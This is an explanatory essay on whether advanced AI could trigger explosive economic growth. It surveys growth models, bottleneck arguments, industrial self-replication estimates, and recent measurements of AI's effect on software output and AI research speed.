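In AI research, part of the limit is the time experiments take. Many calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but each takes just as long unless the chips get faster or a similar advance shortens the run. A company also can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, storing every version would take a structure so large that light couldn't cross it in the age of the universe.

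The rest of the limit comes from coordination. A million agents are useful only if they pursue different ideas and learn from one another's results. Trammell expects agents to do this much better than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately. He describes this as a large one-time gain. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. Developers could eventually make teams of agents more varied than human ones, however.

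Solomonoff's original example also differs from Ord's version in that it adds researchers rather than making the same ones work faster. The equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) are continuous, and spending adds AI researchers to the computer science community. The cost of computing at first halves every four years, then halves faster as the community grows. If yearly spending would initially buy the equivalent of the whole human community, the equations reach infinity, the singularity, after 4.6 years. With a hundredth of that spending, they reach it after 21.5 years. A limit on how many researchers can be useful would undermine these results, but it matters less in Ord's version. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, and thought it probably marked the point where the equations stopped working.

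MacAskill and Moorhouse reply to the problem of sequential steps by pointing out that AI can also think much faster than human brains. An agent that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could finish a year's chain of reasoning in under four days, even if no step could start before the previous one ended. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff added that he expected a machine with n times the capacity to be much more than n times as productive, because its parts can share everything they have worked out, while two scientists can share their work only by talking.

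Faster thinking can greatly shorten a turn of the loop where thinking takes most of the time, as in mathematics, but it helps less elsewhere. If a research cycle takes 100 days, with 60 spent thinking and 40 waiting for experiments, agents that think 100 times as fast would cut it to just under 41 days. Even faster agents would save less than another day. Shortening the cycle much further would require shorter or fewer experiments.

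### How fast could factories and robots copy themselves?

Construction delays the reinvestment loop. Even the quickest case that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, Tesla's factory in Shanghai, took ten months.

Such delays slow growth even when equipment is extremely profitable. If owners reinvest all their earnings and nothing wears out, the growth rate g satisfies

g = R × e^(−g × T)

R is what a dollar of equipment earns in a year, and T is how many years new equipment takes to build. The delay slows growth because owners paid for the equipment finished today out of their earnings T years ago, which were smaller. The table gives the doubling time of the stock of equipment.

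| Yearly earnings per dollar of equipment | No delay | 3 months to build | 1 year to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 8.3 months | 10.2 months | 14.7 months |
| $10 | 25 days | 2.2 months | 4.8 months |
| $100 | 2.5 days | 27 days | 2.5 months |

With a one-year delay, raising earnings a hundredfold makes the stock of equipment double only about six times as fast. Once equipment is profitable enough, owners gain more from building it faster than from raising its earnings. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* reports that Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), expects a fast-growing economy to prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure. The gain from building faster may be one reason to use it.

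*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate for a whole economy. Binder uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings it holds. He replaces human workers with robots and chips, which the economy can also make, then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow.

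| Assumption | Time for physical output to double |
|---|---|
| As much reinvestment as possible | about 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | closer to 2 years |

Even doubling every two years would mean growth of 41 percent a year. However, Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because prices would change too much. He also assumes that no new technology appears, so his economy grows at a steady exponential rate. His estimate therefore supports explosive growth in physical production but not self-sustaining acceleration.

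Estimates based on single robots are much shorter. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a $100,000 robot that does the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year, and get a payback time of just under six months. Neither figure is a doubling time for the economy, since the robots also need factories, steel and electricity. Both calculations also assume that robots still earn human wages as they become far more numerous. In Binder's tables, robots and chips make up so little of total output that even a tenfold increase in their cost would hardly slow growth.

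Yearly doubling would also take time to begin. Today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them, so Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in another two. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production now doubles about every three years on average and can't rise much above its current trend until new factories open. Makers of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, can supply enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, which is 30 times current production. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise.

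With better technology, doubling times could become shorter than Binder's. MacAskill and Moorhouse think physical output could double every few years or even months with current rates of manufacturing, and every few days or weeks when growth peaks. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the number of robots doubled in the first year and that pattern continued, the doubling time would fall below a week after about two years at the fast end of the range and ten at the slow end. These doubling times form the same kind of series as Solomonoff's, so how short they get depends on the minimum time for a turn.

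The argument for a minimum of days or weeks comes from biology. A population of fruit flies, which have brains, limbs and digestive systems, can double its total mass in less than a week in ideal conditions. Duckweed, a floating plant, doubles in under 48 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse take these as signs of what might be possible, though they note that fruit flies, unlike factories, don't need planning permission. The comparison shows that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly. But flies and duckweed grow from materials that are ready to use, whereas robots need refined metals and silicon chips, and nobody has designed a factory that could make all of its own parts in a week.

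Davidson and MacAskill also discuss weekly doubling times in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, where they divide the expansion into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without people, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. The last phase would need technology that doesn't exist yet.

Energy may set a higher minimum. A reader commented that *The industrial explosion* may greatly underestimate how long a solar-powered factory needs to copy itself, because making the copy takes a certain amount of energy. If the factory's panels needed six months to collect that energy, it couldn't copy itself every week, however fast its robots worked.

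## What happens to growth if some work stays slow?

Suppose a job takes a worker ten hours, and agents learn to do nine hours of it instantly. The worker can then finish ten jobs in the time one used to take. Better agents won't raise that number, because their part of the job already takes no time. The remaining hour is a bottleneck, a slow task that limits total output because faster tasks can't substitute for it.

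### How far can output rise?

A whole economy has a similar limit if its tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). The earlier example of partial automation, in which buyers used only half a percent more of a task that became 1 percent cheaper, had an elasticity of 0.5. If agents make a share f of the work instantaneous and the rest continues as before, output can then rise at most to

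1 / (1 − f)

times its starting level. That is twofold if f is 50 percent, tenfold at 90 percent and a hundredfold at 99 percent.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives this limit with f as a share of costs. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so making it infinitely cheap to produce would raise GDP by about 2 percent. Work that people could do remotely from a computer might be a third of GDP. If agents did all of it with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by 50 percent.

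In practice no work is instantaneous. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* describes Benjamin Jones's model of research, which allows for this. If agents do 90 percent of the work ten times as fast as people, output rises 5.3-fold instead of tenfold. For output to rise much more, agents have to become faster and also take over more of the work.

The limit depends heavily on the elasticity and on what happens to the people whose work agents take over. Erdil and Besiroglu assume these people move to the slow tasks, which multiplies the limit by another 1 / (1 − f). The table shows the limit when 90 percent of the work becomes instantaneous.

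| Elasticity of substitution | Workers stay at their old tasks | Workers move to the slow tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

(The worker in the opening example also produced ten times as much. The parts of that job couldn't replace each other at all, but all of the worker's time moved to the slow part, and the two differences cancel.)

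### Why abundance stops adding to growth

The economist William Baumol described the price mechanism behind this limit in 1967. When one part of the economy becomes far more productive, its products become abundant and their prices fall. If buyers have little use for more of them, total spending on them falls too, and people spend more of their money on whatever is still slow to produce.

In the next table, half of the economy speeds up and the other half never changes. The elasticity is 0.5.

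| Output of the fast half | Its share of spending | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 9% | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.00 |

The first tenfold increase in the fast half of the economy raises total output by 82 percent, the second by 9 percent and the third by less than 1 percent. Each part of the economy contributes to GDP growth in proportion to its share of spending. The fast half's share soon becomes very small, so it adds little to GDP growth even though it is growing as quickly as ever.

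Aghion, Jones and Jones write in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that both farming and manufacturing have already gone through this. They conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

The slow work doesn't have to be essential. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of a barista. Machines can already pour coffee, yet a Starbucks barista in Washington, DC, earned over $17 an hour before tips at the time. Richer customers can afford to have a person serve them, and employers have to pay enough to compete with other jobs.

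### What if the slow share keeps shrinking?

So far the slow share has been fixed, which limits the gain to a one-time rise in output. Growth continues only if the slow share keeps shrinking. If that share halves every year, the limit from the first formula doubles every year.

Whether agents keep up their initial pace of taking over slow work matters as much as the pace itself. In the table, half of all work is slow at the start, and agents reduce that share by one percentage point in the first year. In one case, they continue to reduce it by a point each year. In the other, they take over 2 percent of the remaining slow work each year. The limits in the table are for output relative to an economy in which all work is slow.

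| Year | Slow share, falling by one point a year | Limit on output | Slow share, falling by 2 percent of itself a year | Limit on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 25 | 25% | 4 | 30% | 3.3 |
| 40 | 10% | 10 | 22% | 4.5 |
| 45 | 5% | 20 | 20% | 5.0 |
| 49 | 1% | 100 | 19% | 5.4 |
| 50 | 0% | none | 18% | 5.5 |

Cutting the share of slow work from 50 percent to 49 raises the limit by 2 percent, while cutting it from 2 percent to 1 doubles the limit. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore argue that even slow, steady automation would end in a burst of very fast growth, provided it reaches the last task.

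Aghion and colleagues study the second pattern, in which agents always take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks. The economy then grows at a constant rate. In their simulation, people end up with almost none of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income, because those tasks are the scarce ones. This result holds only if automation isn't too fast. If automation outpaces investment, there are too few machines to do all the tasks they could do, and growth depends on how quickly owners can build more.

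The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose agents take over 10 percent of the remaining research tasks each year, the elasticity is 0.5, and the number of human researchers stays the same. Each remaining task gets more researchers every year, so total research effort grows by about 23 percent a year. If ideas get harder to find at the rate estimated for the US economy, technology would grow at a steady rate of nearly 7 percent a year, several times its recent rate.

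Aghion and colleagues find that growth accelerates without end when machines can do every task. If machines do all production and technology improves at a steady rate, the growth rate keeps rising but output is finite at every date. If machines do all research, output becomes infinite at a finite date. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, a singularity is possible even while people still do much of the work. The 13 percent threshold in the model by Davidson, Halperin and their colleagues depends on that value.

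### Weak links in the American economy

Jones and Tonetti call slow tasks "weak links" and try to measure how much they have mattered. They estimate that since 1950, machines in US business have become more productive at a given task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. The sector's productivity growth has come mostly from moving tasks from people to machines. If machines had kept improving but had taken on none of the tasks that people did in 1950, the business sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. Improving machines only at the tasks they already do soon runs into the limit shown in the spending table.

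By their figures, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The share left to people therefore shrank by about 1.7 percent a year, halving roughly every 40 years.

These figures are shaky. Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call heroic. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the productivity gap between machines and people almost disappears. They also assume an elasticity of 0.3 and label the paper preliminary.

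When the model includes a research loop, in which automation produces more ideas and the ideas lead to more automation, growth accelerates for at least the next 50 years, but slowly. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in business generally, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, output becomes infinite, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear.

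The outcome depends on those last tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class. In their model, if 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to 0.5 percent a year, however good the machines become. That is the rate at which people get better at their own tasks, and they chose it by introspection. The model shows convincingly that a few tasks that always need people would prevent runaway growth, but not whether any such tasks will exist.

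### The case against double-digit growth

The economists Moll and Imas (2026) argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in advanced economies within 10 to 15 years, even though they think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun. They consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline, about twice the recent US rate.

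Moll and Imas begin by asking how much richer people will be in 15 years. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, it becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Because growth would start from about 2 percent and take time to rise, it would have to exceed 16.6 percent in later years to produce the same tenfold increase. Moll and Imas expect most people to give much lower growth forecasts when they think about it this way.

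Next, they accept that double-digit growth is possible in theory. A textbook model produces it easily once machines can replace labour. But they argue that such models work only if five assumptions all hold:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI has automated. They might instead spend their money on messy jobs that AI handles badly, on services they want from another person, or on things that need scarce materials.
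- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

Moll and Imas expect some of these to fail. They suspect that people in the AI industry overestimate growth because they extrapolate from their own surroundings. Motivated reasoning and the elegance of growth theory may also contribute. Moll and Imas have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033, though they could win even if growth reached 14 percent.

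The second assumption is Baumol's effect, which makes the argument much stronger than a general appeal to caution. However, double-digit growth does not require everything on the list. If machines could do all the work, an economy could grow that fast through reinvestment alone, without an explosion in technology.

Their method of thinking in levels can also help the other side. Growth of 10 percent a year for 15 years makes an economy 4.2 times as large. The share of all work that agents would have to make instantaneous to produce that increase is:

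| Elasticity of substitution | Workers stay at their old tasks | Workers move to the slow tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 51% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, agents would need to do about half of all work if the people they replaced could find useful jobs elsewhere. They would have to do this within 15 years, at almost no cost, and in hospitals, shops and building sites as well as offices. So this part of the dispute is mostly about how quickly firms will adopt AI.

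The chance that all five assumptions hold also depends on whether they are related. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding and they were unrelated, all five would hold about a third of the time. But Erdil and Besiroglu point out that obstacles to explosive growth probably share causes. If large numbers of very capable AI systems are good at getting around one bottleneck, they are more likely to be good at getting around the next. The chance that all five hold would then be higher than a third.

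### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

In the extended model by Davidson and colleagues, growth explodes despite slow tasks only if automation advances fast enough. The task model by Aghion and colleagues gives a sense of how fast that would have to be. If machines are plentiful and workers keep moving to the tasks that remain, output can grow at a yearly rate of at most

a + x / (1 − σ)

Here a is the yearly growth in people's productivity at the tasks they still do, and x is the yearly rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks. The table uses 0.5 percent for a, as Jones and Tonetti do, and shows the fraction of people's remaining tasks that agents would have to take over each year.

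| Growth of output per year | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| 30% | 16% | 12% | 6% |
| 100% | 38% | 29% | 16% |

Jones and Tonetti estimate that with an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.5, explosive growth would require people's share of tasks to shrink seven to ten times as fast as it has since 1950.

*Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* sketches how automation could go much faster than that. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every six months, and half as many tasks take at least two days as take at least one, with the number halving again at each further doubling of length. The share of tasks left to people would then halve every six months, and AI would go from doing half of an industry's tasks to 97 percent in two years. The post calls this assumption extremely aggressive because it concerns what AI could do and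 ignores how long firms take to use it.

Even very fast automation gives only steady growth if its pace is constant. For growth to keep accelerating, the pace has to keep rising, or people have to keep getting better at the work they still do. Research could make them better at it. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, when machines do all the research, output becomes infinite even though people do all the production, because each new idea makes them more productive. That works only if the ideas also help with slow tasks. Better algorithms might double what a chip designer can do without changing how many toddlers one carer can look after.

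### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine reasons why AI that can replace people in most or all work might still not cause explosive growth, and judge how likely each is to prevent it.

| Objection | Their main reply | Would it prevent explosive growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | The incentives to use AI are enormous | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or equipment runs short | There is room for a roughly hundredfold increase | Unlikely |
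| Automation spreads slowly | The last tasks add the most output | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable to use without supervision | People would keep only some of the work | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| Statistics miss the growth | Official GDP estimates are usually unbiased | Unlikely |
| People prefer human work | Output could still rise many times over | Very unlikely |
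| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| The laws of physics limit output | The limits are still far away | Very unlikely |

Overall, they consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if such AI arrives. This doesn't directly contradict Moll and Imas, who make no claim about the economy in 2080 or 2100.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation looks more feasible than it once did, because training advanced AI takes huge data centres that are hard to hide. Governments could restrict large training runs, use copyright law to keep data from developers, or ban AI from courtrooms and hospitals unless a person supervises it. But as software improves, the same performance takes less computing power, so governments would have to monitor ever smaller computers. Countries that fear falling behind militarily would also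 be reluctant to restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect something like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

Their historical example is England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and the government eventually gave up. This is good evidence that one country can't keep a valuable technology to itself, but weaker evidence about rules on how a country uses technology at home. Even if AI spreads elsewhere, a government can create a bottleneck in its own economy by requiring people to keep doing some of the work, as licensing rules for doctors and lawyers already do.

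Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how far physical inputs could grow. Towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and energy use could grow even more than built-up land. They conclude that output could rise about a hundredfold even if nobody learned to use land or energy more efficiently. At 30 percent growth a year, that would take 17 or 18 years. They also calculate that if research keeps improving technology, growth can accelerate as long as doubling every input that owners can accumulate raises output by at least 60 percent. Because natural resources receive such a small share of world income, doubling everything else would raise output by over 90 percent.

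However, resources' low share of income today doesn't prove that they would stay unimportant, because Baumol's effect applies to them too. If resources account for 5 percent of costs, their supply can't grow at all, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output can rise at most 20-fold. Output could still grow by 30 percent a year for about 11 years before reaching that limit, so scarce resources are a better argument against endless acceleration than against a burst of explosive growth. The time it takes to build power stations and factories may limit growth sooner than the total amount of land or sunlight.

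Equipment has to accumulate quickly as well. China's economy has sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and has reached about 15 percent in single years. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help double the 15 percent rate. But China was catching up with countries that had already developed the technology it needed.

Some tasks could stay slow even if machines did them better, because people prefer a human to do them. Computers beat every human at chess, yet people still pay to watch humans play. Many people may feel the same about therapists and teachers. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks have value only if a person does them. With an elasticity of 0.7, output could still rise roughly 2,000-fold to 20,000-fold. Even if the share were 25 percent and the elasticity only one third, output could rise eightfold, enough for nearly eight years of growth at 30 percent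 a year.

These figures hold only if people who lose other jobs can all move into work that customers want humans to do. If they can't, the eightfold rise in the pessimistic case becomes only twofold. The share of such work may also grow, because people who can have any manufactured product for almost nothing might spend much more of their money on live performances, personal care and other people's attention, as the example of the barista suggests.

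Human work of this kind might not be a bottleneck, though. The economist Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for output to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. If concerts are supplementary, a shortage of musicians makes concerts expensive but doesn't stop the rest of the economy from growing. A model with a single elasticity below 1 can't capture this distinction, because every task in it is a bottleneck.

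Erdil and Besiroglu add that human preferences might hold back GDP without holding back chip production, energy use or military power. These may matter more than GDP to anyone worried about what AI could do to the world.

### Which disagreements can evidence settle?

Several of these disputes are about observable facts. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* proposes watching which jobs AI can automate, how much friction slows its use, and whether it can automate innovation. Data could also show whether displaced workers find useful jobs elsewhere and whether governments require people to stay involved. Moll and Imas's case for the next 10 to 15 years depends largely on the answers to questions like these, so it will become clearer fairly soon whether they are right.

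How easily tasks can replace one another is much harder to settle. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the US. Jones and Tonetti cite a newer estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 but use 0.3. Their figure of 0.3 may be consistent with these estimates, because the elasticity in their model is between tasks. Firms can also respond to higher wages by giving whole tasks to machines, so capital and labour may replace each other more easily than tasks do.

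All of these estimates come from economies in which prices changed far less than they would if most work became nearly free. Small differences between the estimates also greatly change how much output could grow. If agents made 90 percent of tasks instantaneous and workers moved to the rest, the maximum increase in output would be 66-fold with an elasticity of 0.45 and almost 50 million-fold with an elasticity of 0.87.

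## What do the measurements show so far?

Software development is the best place to look for early signs of runaway growth, because it is the most advanced use of generative AI so far. Agents clearly help programmers write code faster, but it is less clear how much this increases the output of finished software, improves AI or grows the economy.

### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI models tasks that people have also done, and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. A model's time horizon is usually the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts. The horizon measures how hard a task AI can do, so a horizon of 40 hours doesn't mean that a model works for 40 hours, or that it does 40 hours' work faster than a person would.

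METR published new figures in November 2026. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. In METR's own post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

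Measuring longer horizons requires longer test tasks, and METR has to estimate how long people would take on some of them. A bigger problem is that most tests use tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are also the tasks that developers can most easily train models to do. METR therefore added some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of those tests useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

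Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are far shorter in the work that OpenAI and Google give to AI. At an 80 percent success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This is a fair reason not to treat test scores as a measure of office work. But employees may give agents harder assignments as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

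Experiments that time people give much smaller numbers. In randomised trials, programmers using AI finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 percent faster, but experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took 19 percent longer with it. These trials mostly tested tools that are now out of date. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, though people may not judge their own productivity accurately.

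### Does faster coding produce more software?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that a programmer submits for checking before they go into the product. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

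Not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. They compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. About 12 percent came as soon as a developer started using it, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, gave average gains of 14 and 18 percent, with weak statistical support. The researchers think these methods miss gains that grow over time.

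The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI raised output by 44 percent in projects started since 2022, but the 12 percent increase in older projects was too small to distinguish from chance.

Checking became the bottleneck because the company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many to check. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent. Catalini and colleagues predicted this shortage of human checking. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, which is reassuring, but some faults take years to appear.

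The gain also became more expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the company's main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The monthly spending per developer is still small compared with an engineer's salary. The company did not limit AI use and was keen to adopt it, so He and colleagues suggest treating their results as an upper bound for the industry.

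A pull request is only an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, through to the release of finished versions. They matched each developer who adopted AI with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from software that suggests the next line of code to agents that complete an assignment alone.

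| What they counted | Level after adopting AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Sets of changes saved | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180 percent increase in saved changes led to only 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, lower than any of the economy-wide estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu cite. With that elasticity, making 90 percent of the work instantaneous would raise output at most 2.2-fold in the simple task model where workers stay at their old tasks. Firms may get around this limit as they reorganise, or as agents take over reviewing and releasing software too.

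Customers haven't used more software either. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps have appeared in three of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them; the data can't show which. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

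### Is AI speeding up AI research?

More apps would add to output once. Runaway growth needs AI that helps to make better AI, and Cunningham and colleagues have tried to calculate whether it does so strongly enough. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × u × c > 1

Here r is the returns to research, u is the proportional increase in research effort when AI scores one point higher, and c is the number of points the score rises when AI software becomes e (about 2.7) times as efficient. Using e keeps the algebra simple.

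Based on past growth, r is about 1, because the efficiency of AI software has roughly tripled each year, and so have the researchers and chips devoted to improving it. With c at about 6.5, each extra point would have to raise research effort by at least 15 percent for the product to exceed 1.

Nobody has measured u directly, so Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic's staff said a model from about the same time as Opus 4.8 made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well short of the 15 percent threshold. To reach that threshold, AI would have had to make research more than nine times as productive.

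Even the 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain, and research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster engineers don't supply. But 9 percent is an average, and the later points may have added more than the early ones. If productivity had risen only 1.5-fold over the first eight points, the last eight would have added about 12 percent each.

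The conclusion also depends on the estimate that efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates, from 2.5-fold for one part of the process to 10-fold for the whole. In the table, I vary only that estimate and the gain in productivity. The last two columns give the product r × u × c.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Research gain needed per point | Strength of the loop if AI made research 4 times as productive | Strength if only twice |
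|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

If the highest estimate of efficiency gains and the staff's own estimate of productivity were both right, the loop would already be strong enough for growth to run away. That combination is unlikely, but it shows that the calculation can rule out very little.

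A newer METR study, from November 2026, examined AI progress at Anthropic. According to a summary on the blog thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study found that AI capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the change. The faster pace is much clearer when METR includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version, so outsiders can't check this.

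A loop can double the pace of progress without being strong enough to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop with a strength of 0.5 would eventually double the pace and then leave it there, provided that companies kept adding chips and staff at the usual rate. The table's estimate of 0.56 would multiply the pace by 2.3, so a doubling is compatible with that estimate. However, a loop takes time to have its full effect, so a doubling within about a year could mean that this one is already stronger than Cunningham and colleagues estimated. A better test would be whether progress keeps speeding up when a company stops adding chips and staff.

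Other signs of AI's role in research are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that by mid-August 2026, its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every day a human employee worked. This measures the agents' running time, not their discoveries, and OpenAI was also adding computing power. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of its human researchers. Claude's were better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Models did worse when METR asked them to design tests, perhaps because that takes more originality than choosing the next step in an existing project.

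### Who is paying for the computing power?

The reinvestment loop requires agents to earn enough to pay for more agents. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies still finance most of their spending from outside investment, although their revenue has grown about threefold a year, and faster at a few companies such as Anthropic.

The world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. If revenue only triples each year, revenue per unit of computing power falls by about 9 percent a year. Chips could still be as good an investment as before, because a dollar also buys more computing power each year. But these figures don't show the rising earnings per dollar that would make the reinvestment loop accelerate.

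Investors' money can keep computing power growing quickly for years before anyone knows whether agents can earn back what they cost. Investors may be right to expect large profits later, but if they lost confidence, companies would have to slow down to a pace their revenue could support.

Revenue understates what AI is worth to its users. In one set of experiments, researchers asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots, and the total value was well above what the companies earned. But users keep that extra value, so the companies can't spend it on chips.

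Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion.

### Has the wider economy sped up?

In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three. That output gain would add less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, about a hundredth of the growth rate that counts as explosive.

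This is partly because software is only about 2 percent of US GDP. Even if every developer released 30 percent more software, and the new software was worth as much as the old, GDP would rise by only about 0.6 percent. Executives might also fail to notice small improvements, or underestimate what agents will soon be able to do. But so many of them would be unlikely to miss a large effect on the economy.

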